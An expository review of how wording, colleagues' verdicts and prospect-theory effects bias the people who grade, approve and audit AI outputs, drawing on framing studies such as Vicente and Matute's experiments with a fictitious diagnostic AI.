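# Framing effects and peer imitation among people who review AI outputs

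## What people who review AI outputs do, and what counts as a bias

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often have reviewers, who grade, approve or audit its output. Developers train new systems on reviewers' verdicts, and hospitals, employers and courts may rely on reviewers to stop mistakes. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires human oversight of AI in fields it classes as high-risk, including hiring, law enforcement and health care.

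A reviewer's verdict on the same output can change. Two possible causes are the wording used to present the output and a colleague's earlier verdict. Whether such a change is a mistake depends on the job, what the reviewer could know, and whether the change increases or reduces errors.

### Three review jobs

Graders supply training data by comparing two AI responses to the same request. Their choices become preference labels, which record which response people judged better. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which then scores new responses automatically. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes one project with 16 graders. Each grader saw a research question above two AI-written reports, shown side by side under the neutral names "Report 1" and "Report 2". The grader had to pick one, with no ties,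 and explain the main reason in one to three sentences. The project suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flagged any comparison that took less than three. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of preference labels, combines verdicts differently. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the final score was the average of the three scores closest to one another. If one of four graders disagrees with the rest, that grader's score has no effect on the label, even if only that grader noticed a mistake.

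Graders are responsible for the quality of their labels. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), projects usually check label quality by measuring agreement between graders and mixing in tasks with known answers, and they retrain graders or discard labels when quality falls too low.

An approver decides about a single output before anyone acts on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a hypothetical example from radiology. An AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of acute bleeding. The radiologist sees the scan with these marks, accepts or overrides the finding, and can rewrite the report. The radiologist is responsible for this patient, who may be harmed by a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or an unnecessary treatment. Approval is harder when the output is one of many steps in a task carried out by an AI agent. *AI Agents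 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the approver must then judge each step as an expert would while keeping the agent's plan, goals and earlier actions in mind, and that current interfaces do little to help.

Auditors review decisions after they have been made. In the same radiology example, the auditor is a senior radiologist who checks past decisions for a pattern of errors, using software that records diagnoses and flags possible misdiagnoses. If there is a pattern, the hospital can restrict the tool to certain patient groups or suspend it, so the auditor's responsibility is mostly towards future patients. An auditor who cannot reread every scan has to work from a sample, which magnifies errors of judgement. In a sample of 50 reports, wrongly passing one lowers the hospital's estimated fault rate by two percentage points.

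One person can hold more than one of these roles. Gaube and colleagues found a different problem when they applied their scheme to hiring. Two officially appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

### The four results of a review

Where an output is plainly faulty or plainly sound, a review can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer passes it | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
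| **Faulty output** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |
| **Sound output** | Correct pass | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Both terms describe a result without specifying the cause. A reviewer may accept a wrong output because they trust the machine, are tired, or saw a colleague accept it.

Accepting a faulty output and rejecting a sound one are both errors, and they have to be counted together. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, describes an invented hospital where a tool diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the doctors manage 80%. If the tool makes 100 diagnoses and 10 are faulty, a doctor who accepts them all makes 10 errors, all of them over-reliance. A more careful doctor might catch half of the faulty diagnoses but also reject one in ten of the sound ones. This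 doctor would accept 5 faulty diagnoses and reject 9 sound ones, for a total of 14 errors. The careful doctor may still do less harm if a faulty diagnosis injures someone and a needless rejection wastes half an hour. Researchers therefore separate how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before rejecting an output (criterion).

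Grading fits the table less well. A grader can be wrong when only one of two responses contains a false statement, but there may be no correct answer when the responses differ in tone or length. *Users as Annotators* calls this difficulty fundamental to preference data.

### Framing effects

A frame is one of several ways to describe or ask about the same facts, and a framing effect is a change of verdict caused by a change of frame when the facts stay the same. The facts must stay the same because a reviewer who learns something new from the second description has good reason to decide differently. Decision theorists use the term description invariance for the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them.

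The best-known violation is the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman posed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would, and 22% chose the certain option. Both groups had the same options, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and the two gambles have the same odds and outcomes.

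Each student saw only one version, so the effect is a difference between two groups and no individual gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman explain it with prospect theory, in which people count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become more willing to gamble when they face losses. The original gap of 50 percentage points is larger than most later ones. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar tasks, in which 63% chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a gap of 22 points.

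The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing presents a single property in one of two ways, as when a shop labels minced beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Reviewers of AI outputs encounter it when they read accuracy figures on a screen, since the same figures could be given as error rates. Goal framing concerns the reasons for doing something, as when a hospital tells its reviewers either that checking the record protects patients or that failing to check it endangers them. Kühberger finds the evidence strong for risky-choice framing and weaker, though mostly positive, for attribute framing. For goal framing, several meta-analyses found effects that were tiny and mostly not significant, and he concludes that there is probably no effect.

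Much framing research falls outside the strict definition. A politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a budget problem, but these are different considerations, and someone who weighs them differently violates no principle. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007. About 60% studied this sort of emphasis, and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions.

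### Peer imitation and other explanations for the same verdict

Peer imitation occurs when a reviewer moves their verdict towards a colleague's because the colleague gave it. The reviewer may take the colleague's verdict as evidence or may not want to differ. Two people who reach the same verdict separately have not imitated each other.

Several causes can lead a reviewer to pass a faulty output, and they can look identical from the outside. Suppose an AI system condenses a patient's record into one paragraph and leaves out a bleeding episode on page nine. The hospital's rules count that as a fault, but a reviewer passes the summary.

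A reviewer who approves a summary shows a framing effect if the approval screen reads "19 of 20 key items included" and they would have rejected the summary if the screen had read "1 of 20 key items missing". The reviewer is imitating a peer if the screen shows that a colleague has passed the summary and they would otherwise have checked page nine of the source document.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. In the example, the reviewer never opens the record, because the software is usually right, but would have opened it if a junior doctor had written the summary.

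In anchoring, a person's judgement stays too close to a number they have seen. For example, a reviewer who sees a quality score of 92 out of 100 might take off a few points and give the output 88, which is above the pass mark of 80. Had the screen shown 70, the reviewer would have rejected the same output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) as showing anchoring. Participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. However, automation bias could produce the same result, because the number came from a machine. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to present the same number as a person's guess or as the result of a lottery.

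Confirmation bias starts from a belief that the reviewer already holds, whatever its source. For example, a reviewer who has decided that a patient is a routine case reads the record but notices the lines that match the summary and gives too little weight to those that don't. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, but people who trusted the machine from the start might have behaved similarly.

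The reviewer may instead have read page nine and thought the episode too minor to mention. In that case the reviewer simply disagrees with the hospital's rule, and rewording the screen or hiding the colleague's verdict would not change that.

Reviewers also change their own judgments over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten graders judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. In the other 24, their preference reversed or disappeared, although nobody had changed the wording or shown them a colleague's opinion. A study that shows a reviewer two wordings a few days apart has to allow for about this much inconsistency before attributing a change to the framing. Ten people is a small group, however, and preferences between AI responses are probably less stable than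 judgments about a missing fact.

### When a changed verdict is reasonable

Even a genuine framing effect can be rational, because a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice of words. Kühberger describes an account of this by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, who call it information leakage. Speakers tend to describe a thing by a property when it has more of that property than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full, for example, has probably seen it emptier. Similarly, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is better than expected, so a listener who leans towards that programme is drawing a sensible conclusion from the phrasing.

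Two descriptions of "the same facts" may be logically equivalent, meaning each follows from the other, or, in a stronger sense, also equivalent as evidence. Logically equivalent descriptions can differ as evidence because somebody's choice between them can carry information. They are equivalent as evidence only if the choice carried no information, for instance because a coin toss decided it. Experimenters often assign wordings at random, but their participants generally don't know that and may interpret the words as they would in conversation.

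Another weakness of the disease problem is that it describes the gamble more fully than the certain option. "200 people will be saved" omits what happens to the other 400, whereas the gamble includes both of its outcomes. Kühberger and others found that the effect disappears when the certain option also mentions the 400. This might be because readers then see both frames at once. But the effect also disappears when the experimenter instead deletes part of the gamble, such as the two-in-three chance that nobody will be saved. That deletion adds no second frame, so incomplete description seems to explain much of the effect.

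Kühberger's conclusion that framing effects show how well people adapt to ordinary communication does not fully explain them. He reports an experiment with starlings that had learned to expect either one food pellet or seven. When offered a choice between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six, the birds showed a pattern comparable to the human one, although they had no speaker's intentions to interpret. He also grants that it is harder to defend different preferences for a project with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance of failure. In AI review, too, there is often no speaker whose choice of words is informative. If a designer fixed the wording of the approval screen months ago for every summary, the reviewer can learn nothing from it about the summary of a particular patient's record.

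Reviewers have more reason to be influenced by a colleague's verdict than by framing, because the colleague may have read part of the output that they haven't. Following that verdict can be a hurried reviewer's best option.

For these reasons, a changed verdict is not necessarily harmful, and the test is whether the reviewer became less accurate. We can't test that with the disease problem, because neither programme is the correct choice, but we can with another problem in Tversky and Kahneman's paper. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, which 73% chose, was the certain gain with the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination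 gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one. Nothing implied by the wording of the original decisions could justify choosing the worse combination.

To apply the test to reviewers, an experimenter needs outputs with known faults and must choose what to compare the results with. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions before and after consulting a version of GPT-3.5. They moved towards its answer both when it was right, by an amount equivalent to going from 50% to about 82% confidence, and when it was wrong, from 50% to about 69%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75%, the same as the model alone, if they had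 copied its every answer.

When graders compare responses that have no correct ranking, researchers can't measure accuracy and have to measure consistency instead. If one wording of the question leads graders to prefer the first response and an equivalent wording leads them to prefer the second, a reward model trained on either set of labels will learn the effect of the wording as well as differences between the responses.

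## Describing an AI system by its accuracy or by its error rate

Before reviewers start work, someone usually tells them how good the AI system is. A hospital could say that a diagnostic tool is correct 80% of the time or that it is wrong 20% of the time. This choice of wording is an example of attribute framing. In 1988 Levin and colleagues found that people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than a "50% failure rate". *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether the wording also changes how readily people follow an AI's wrong advice. The participants were students and online volunteers doing a simulated task, not professional reviewers.

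### An AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample

In the first experiment, 175 students played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. For some participants, a dark majority meant the patient had the disease, and for the others, a light majority did.

After a practice round, participants judged 60 samples with the help of a fictitious AI, which placed the label "positive" or "negative" above each picture. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. These were seeded errors, mistakes that the experimenters had planted to see whether people would catch them. None came among the first ten samples, because an early mistake might have put people off the AI. The experimenters then switched the AI off, and participants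 judged 25 more samples alone. Five of these had the 40/60 mix that the AI had mislabelled, and another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells.

All participants first read that the system offers recommendations to help doctors classify samples. One group also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and another group read that 80% were correct. The third group read nothing about accuracy. The AI's real error rate was 10 in 60, or about 17%, which Vicente and Matute rounded to 20%. The table gives each group's errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

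| Sentence about accuracy | Participants | Errors with AI help | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| None | 59 | 29% | 19% |

People who do this kind of task without AI make errors on at most 6% of samples, according to earlier work by the same researchers. Most of the errors in the middle column therefore probably come from over-reliance on the AI.

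When the AI was right, the three groups did about equally well. The hardest of those samples had 60% dark cells, and error rates on them ranged from 5% in the uninformed group to 7% in the "20% wrong" group. Reading about the AI's errors caused hardly any under-reliance. Caution was easy in this task because anyone who doubted a label could look at the picture and see which colour was more common.

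### Did the wording matter, or only the information?

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the AI's error rate reduced the influence of its mistakes but stating its accuracy did not. They suggest that organisations highlight the error rate. Their data give some support for telling reviewers about errors, but much less for preferring one wording over the other.

The analysis split the samples that the AI got wrong into three blocks of five, two with AI help and one without. In the second block, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = .022). By then the uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more, while the other two groups had stayed about as cautious as before. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the uninformed group (p = .262). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one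 observed if there were no real difference, and values below .05 usually count as significant.

Neither of those comparisons tests the effect of framing, because the uninformed group had less information. The direct contrast between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" does test it, and in the second block that difference was far from significant (p = .997). No two groups differed significantly in the first or third block. Only the group told the error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, but this doesn't show that the error rate worked and the accuracy figure didn't, because two groups with similar results can easily fall on either side of a significance threshold.

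The p-value of .997 also makes the two frames look more alike than they were. It is consistent with a correction for all 36 comparisons among the nine averages (three groups in three blocks). Without the correction, the p-value is about .42 for the difference between the frames and about .015 for the difference between "80% correct" and saying nothing. The second would stay just below .05 if corrected for only the three comparisons within the block, so the accuracy figure may have helped too.

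Across the AI-assisted phase, the "20% wrong" group made 7 percentage points fewer errors than the "80% correct" group. Given how much individuals varied, a rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from 5 points in favour of the accuracy wording to 19 points in favour of the error wording. An experiment would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 7 points. The averages fall in the order that Vicente and Matute predicted, both with and without the AI, so a modest framing effect is quite possible, but this experiment was too small to establish one.

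Even the benefit of telling people how accurate the AI is remains somewhat uncertain. Errors also depended on which colour meant disease (p = .003), although the two versions of the task were mirror images. When Vicente and Matute included this factor in an analysis of the AI-assisted phase, the overall difference among the three groups was no longer significant (p = .068). After the AI was turned off, the groups did not differ significantly on the samples it had got wrong or on the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Participants put these evenly split samples in the category that the AI's mistakes favoured 45% of the time after "20% wrong", 46% after "80% correct" and 54% after no figure.

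If a larger study did find that people respond differently to the two wordings, the difference might not be irrational. Both sentences began with "It is important to note that", so someone who reads the one about wrong recommendations could reasonably infer that the speaker is worried about them. This would be the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie describe.

### Why the "80% correct" group estimated more errors

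At the end, participants estimated what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The uninformed group came closest to the true 17%, with an average estimate of 22%. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. Oddly, the group that read the more flattering description gave the highest estimate, even though it had followed the wrong labels at least as often as the "20% wrong" group.

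They may have been disappointed. Research at the University at Buffalo, reported in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025), suggests a possible mechanism. People who have heard that an AI is competent tend to forgive a small mistake but stop trusting it after a major one. (Calling an AI competent adds an opinion about it, so this is not framing in the strict sense.) Ten failures on the same kind of sample might count as a major disappointment. But disappointed people should have stopped following the labels, and the "80% correct" group was not especially likely to do so. In the third experiment, the participants who followed the AI's mistakes most often also tended to think it was more accurate.

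A mix-up between percentages fits the numbers better. The question asked for the percentage of errors, but this group had read the percentage of correct answers, so some people may have entered that instead. Their estimates were unusually spread out, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, compared with 14.1 in the "20% wrong" group and 13.4 in the uninformed group. If 8 of the 52 people had answered "80" and the other 44 had answered like the "20% wrong" group, the average would be about 35% and the standard deviation about 23 points, very close to the real results.

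People could also have anchored on the number 80, which would have pulled everyone's estimate upwards. A mix-up would leave a cluster of answers around 80, whereas anchoring would shift most answers by a moderate amount. Vicente and Matute have published their data, so anyone can check which pattern they show.

The uninformed group estimated the AI's failure rate most accurately, yet followed its mistakes most often. These participants gave their estimate only at the end, so they may have realised too late how often the AI failed. But a reviewer can also know that a tool fails once in six outputs without knowing which one is faulty.

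### General warnings that an AI can be wrong

An organisation often has no reliable error rate to give. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute tested a warning without numbers on 198 people recruited online. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make erroneous recommendations. The AI was now always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells.

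The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group that read the warning but had no AI help. The table shows the errors on the samples that the AI got wrong, averaged over the two versions of the colour rule.

| | First 60 samples | Later samples, with no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| AI help and warning | 17% | 14% |
| AI help, no warning | 30% | 28% |
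| **Experiment 3** | | |
| AI help and warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Warning, no AI help | 4% | 6% |

In Experiment 2 the warning reduced errors significantly (p = .005), and the benefit did not fade when the AI was off. Among warned participants, 93% said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, compared with 82% of the other group. The comparison somewhat overstates the warning's effect, because the other group had read only a sentence in the AI's favour.

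The warning's benefit almost vanished in Experiment 3 for people with AI help. The experiment used the same message and recruitment platform, and the main change to the instructions was a note on when the AI would be on or off. Nothing in the design obviously explains the smaller benefit, and chance may explain much of the difference. In an average of both experiments weighted by sample size, people with AI help made errors on about 24% of these samples with a warning and 32% without one.

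Vicente and Matute still see a protective effect in the later phase of Experiment 3, because the unwarned AI users made significantly more errors than the people who had never had AI help, while the warned AI users did not. This reasoning has the same problem as in the first experiment, since warned and unwarned AI users did not differ significantly from each other. The 9-point gap between them would be borderline even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The warned users' error rate was also still 15%, more than twice the 6% among people who had never had AI help.

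The third group, which worked without the AI, is the most informative part of the study. Each participant judged ten samples of each kind, so the error rates can be added across kinds. People working alone made about 2 errors in the first 60 samples, while people with AI help made about 4, whether or not they had read the warning. The AI's labels contained 10 errors, so the assisted participants caught most of them. The AI's help saved each person about one error on samples that people found hard to judge unaided, but added about three on samples where the AI was wrong. Anyone who compared the assisted participants only with the AI would conclude that human review worked well, although the same people would have done better without the AI.

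Vicente and Matute argue that organisations may accept an AI that is less accurate than a careful person when they use it to handle more cases, reduce fatigue or cut staff costs. This is their reply to the objection that few employers would buy an AI for a task that people do almost perfectly alone.

Stronger warnings may reduce over-reliance on software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) examined software that marks possible cancers on breast scans. Earlier research had found that wrong marks make people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. In the first experiment, telling participants that the software could err had no effect on this over-reliance. In the second, a stronger message about the costs of using the software reduced it, and a third experiment, in which cancers were rarer, gave a similar result. Although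 the title uses the word "framing", these messages added information, so the results are evidence about warnings and not about equivalent descriptions.

### Why earlier experiments seem to disagree

In 2005, Lacson and colleagues had people look for a signal letter among other letters with an automated aid. Vicente and Matute cite this experiment as evidence that people used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. They don't say how large the effect was or which wording led to more use.

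Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, compared a positive description of an AI's performance, a negative one and none. Participants accepted the AI's suggestion more, and found it more reasonable, when they had no information about its performance. They also found it more reasonable when the message came before their decision than after it. In Vicente and Matute's account of this line of work, the task was to choose what to keep after being stranded in a desert, and it made no difference whether people read "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate".

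Vicente and Matute's statistics remove much of the apparent conflict between these three studies. The two researchers found that people were more cautious when given a figure than when given none, at least when the figure was an error rate, but did not find a significant difference between giving the error rate and giving the accuracy rate. Kim and Song's results follow the same pattern, so only Lacson and colleagues' results differ.

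A more recent driving-simulator experiment with 30 people, *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), also found that framing had no significant effect on whether people followed an automated car's suggestions or how much they trusted it. Participants read a description of the car before each of 16 trips on a foggy road. A car that was right 75% of the time was described as having either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "a relatively low chance of driving task failure". At a junction, the car suggested braking or going straight on, and the participant had seven seconds to decide. Average trust was slightly higher after the description that mentioned failure, at 3.56 out of 5 against 3.47. However, both descriptions of the 75% car sound reassuring, and every participant read both kinds, so this was a weak test of a warning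 like "20% wrong".

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the remaining disagreement. In the tissue and driving experiments, people could check the advice by looking at the cells or the road, and that evidence could outweigh a sentence they had read earlier. Someone who only glimpses a letter has less evidence and may rely more on what they have heard about the aid. This explanation is incomplete, because participants in the desert task also couldn't easily check the advice, yet that experiment found no framing effect.

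Feedback should work in a similar way. A person who learns after every decision whether the aid was right soon forms their own estimate of its accuracy, so the opening sentence should matter less. Vicente and Matute gave no such feedback after practice, but the AI's mistakes were visible to anyone who looked closely.

Stakes are a less convincing explanation. Vicente and Matute describe their medical setting as closer to real life and higher in stakes than the letter and desert tasks. But the patients were imaginary, so no participant could harm anyone by following a wrong label. None of these experiments shows how a radiologist responsible for a real patient would respond to the two wordings.

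Sample size is probably the most important factor. The desert task had 120 participants, about 40 per description, and Vicente and Matute compared groups of 52 and 64 people. A study with groups of this size would detect a large framing effect but could easily miss a gap of five or ten points. The studies that found no significant difference are therefore compatible with a small effect.

### When extra caution adds errors

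Kim and Song's participants accepted less of the AI's advice after reading about its performance. Whether that was an improvement depends on which advice they rejected. In the tissue task, participants who doubted the advice could look again and usually got the answer right. In harder tasks, a reviewer may become more suspicious without getting better at finding faults.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who can't tell good answers from bad ones reads a warning and reverses ten answers at random. On average, two of the ten were wrong and eight were right, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 26. The warning has made the reviewer more willing to reject outputs (a change in criterion) without making them better at telling which ones are wrong (their sensitivity).

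*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result close to this example, from an experiment that compared ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The presentation changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

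*Leaving money on the table* (2025) concerns tasks in which people detect a signal with the help of a diagnostic aid. People in these tasks typically rely on the aid too little, rather than too much, and so perform below the level they could reach with it. A prominent error rate could make reviewers like these less accurate.

A more specific figure may help more than rewording the average. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared several kinds of information about a decision aid, including its hit rate (the share of real problems that it flags) and its predictive value (the share of its flags that are real problems). People who saw predictive values, or a single overall figure, relied on the aid more appropriately and scored higher than people who saw hit rates and the corresponding rates for cases without a problem. A reviewer looking at a flagged output needs to know how often flags are right,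 and a hit rate doesn't give that directly.

Vicente and Matute's AI was right about 83% of all samples but wrong about every sample with 40% dark cells. Describing it as "80% correct" or "20% wrong" would not lead reviewers to look harder at those samples in particular. A hospital that knew about such a weakness could tell reviewers which kind of sample the AI gets wrong, which would give them information that neither framing contains.

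## Gains, losses and probabilities in decisions to approve or reject

A reviewer who knows how often an AI system fails still has to decide whether to pass or redo a particular output. Passing it is a gamble because it may be faulty, while redoing it takes an amount of work that the reviewer can usually predict. The formulas of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 and later used to explain the disease problem, predict which verdicts a change of wording will reverse. Most of the evidence for these formulas comes from choices about money, and few experiments have tested them on people reviewing AI outputs.

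### Prospect theory in formulas

Tversky and Kahneman published the version that most researchers now use in 1992. The value function turns an outcome x, counted from the reference point, into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for a loss (x < 0)

The reference point is the state from which a person measures gains and losses. A manager who expected to spend 100 on a job and spends 60 may count a gain of 40, while one who expected to spend nothing counts the same 60 as a loss.

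The exponent α sets the curvature. If α is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant had an exponent of 0.88, which makes a gain of 100 worth about 1.84 times as much as a gain of 50, rather than twice as much. The factor λ measures loss aversion. They estimated λ at 2.25, so a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

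The weighting function replaces the probability p of an outcome with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. With a lower γ, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. At γ = 0.751, the formula raises probabilities below about 40% and lowers those above.

An option's value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its weight. This sum is enough for options with at most one gain and one loss, as in all the examples below. Some AI developers use training objectives built on prospect theory.

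### A doubtful report described as a cost or as a saving

Suppose an AI system has written a report, and the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is faulty. Passing it costs the firm 100 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound. Redoing it costs 50 for certain, so both options cost 50 on average.

One manager describes the choice in terms of costs. Redoing the report will cost 50, and passing it brings a 50% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing nothing. Another manager has already set aside 100 to cover the report and describes the same choice in terms of savings. Redoing the report will save 50 of it, and passing the report brings a 50% chance of saving all 100 and a 50% chance of saving nothing.

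With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.751, the 50% chance has a weight of about 0.47. Before adjusting for loss aversion, an amount of 100 has a value of 57.5, and an amount of 50 has a value of 31.3.

| Description | Value of redoing | Value of passing | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −31.3 × λ | 0.47 × (−57.5 × λ) = −27.2 × λ | Passing |
| Saving | 31.3 | 0.47 × 57.5 = 27.2 | Redoing |

The verdict reverses although the money is the same. Loss aversion doesn't cause the reversal, because λ doesn't appear in the second row, and in the first row it multiplies both options, so any positive value gives the same ranking.

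The curvature of the value function is enough to cause the reversal. Losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50, so an even chance of losing 100 seems better than a certain loss of 50. Saving 100 also feels less than twice as good as saving 50, so a certain saving of 50 seems better than an even chance of saving 100. Probability weighting strengthens the effect because people give a probability of 0.5 a weight of only 0.47, so the uncertain outcome counts for less whether it is described as a loss or a gain.

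According to the formulas, someone without these biases would redo the report if the chance of a fault were above 50%. The cost description raises that threshold to about 60%, and the saving description lowers it to about 40%. With either description, reviewers would redo a report that is 90% likely to be faulty.

Reviewers more often face outputs that are probably sound. Suppose the chance of a fault is only 5%, so the expected loss from approving the report is 5. The reviewer would redo the report at a cost of up to about 7 under the cost description, and up to about 13 under the saving description. Both limits are too high because people give a 5% chance a weight of nearly 10%. The usual summary of prospect theory, that people gamble when they face losses, therefore fails for unlikely losses. If redoing the report cost 10, the reviewer would still approve it under one description and redo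 it under the other, but here redoing it would be the mistake because it costs more than the expected loss.

Curvature may not explain the experimental results. Kühberger argues that incomplete descriptions produce much of the effect in the disease problem. DeKay (2026) replicated and extended earlier work and reached the conclusion in the paper's title, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. The managers above describe every outcome, so their wording should have much less effect if Kühberger is right than if DeKay is.

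### Little credit for being right, heavy blame for being wrong

Loss aversion matters when the same option can bring either a gain or a loss. For example, a reviewer may be deciding whether to override an AI's recommendation. A correct override earns 10 units of credit, a wrong one brings 20 units of blame, and following the AI brings neither. The reviewer is 80% sure that the AI is wrong.

On average, overriding gains the reviewer 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, so it is worth doing. Under prospect theory with the same α and γ, the credit has a value of 7.6 and a weight of 0.71. The blame has a value of 14.0 before loss aversion and a weight of 0.25. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the total is 5.4 − 3.5 = 1.9, and the reviewer still overrides. With λ = 2.25, the blame term grows to 7.8 and the total falls to −2.5, so the reviewer accepts a recommendation they think is probably wrong.

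In this example the reviewer has to be about 87% sure before overriding, compared with 69% without loss aversion. Much of the remaining caution is sensible, because a wrong override brings twice as much blame as a correct one brings credit, and even someone with no biases would need to be 67% sure. If the organisation made credit and blame equal, the loss-averse reviewer's threshold would fall to about 75%.

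The result is over-reliance, but better training in spotting faults would not necessarily fix it, because the reviewer has already noticed the problem and is afraid to act on it.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops this idea into a general model. Its main example is a judge who receives an algorithm's advice about whether to jail or release a defendant. The judge compares each possible result with what would have happened if they had followed the advice. A mistake made against the advice therefore feels like a loss and counts λ times as much as a mistake made by following it.

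The model carries over to a reviewer who can pass or reject an output. Let R be the cost of rejecting a sound output and F the cost of passing a faulty one. The reviewer passes an output if its chance of being faulty is no higher than a threshold:

| Recommendation | Threshold | With R = F and λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | R / (R + F) | 50% |
| Pass | λR / (λR + F) | 67% |
| Reject | R / (R + λF) | 33% |

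These percentages refer to what the reviewer believes after treating the recommendation as evidence. A sensible reviewer would change that belief on hearing that a good tool recommends rejection. The recommendation also shifts the threshold, so it influences the verdict in two ways.

The two researchers prove that, in their model, a stronger dislike of making a mistake by going against advice never improves decisions and can make a recommendation worse than none, because reviewers stop acting on information the algorithm lacks. The harm is greatest in hard cases, because a reviewer who is certain of the right answer doesn't fear making a mistake, so the recommendation can't distort the decision.

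One remedy in the model is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that reviewers decide borderline cases using their own information. The proof assumes that the reviewer and the organisation agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a reviewer cared too little about passing faulty outputs, for instance, fear of going against a recommendation to reject could improve the results.

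### Which default sets the reference point

Some review systems approve an output unless the reviewer flags it, and others reject it unless the reviewer clears it. McLaughlin and Spiess treat a recommendation as a default action, and their formulas can also describe a default set by an organisation. If the reviewer takes the default as the reference point, "approve unless flagged" should work like a recommendation to pass, and "reject unless cleared" like a recommendation to reject.

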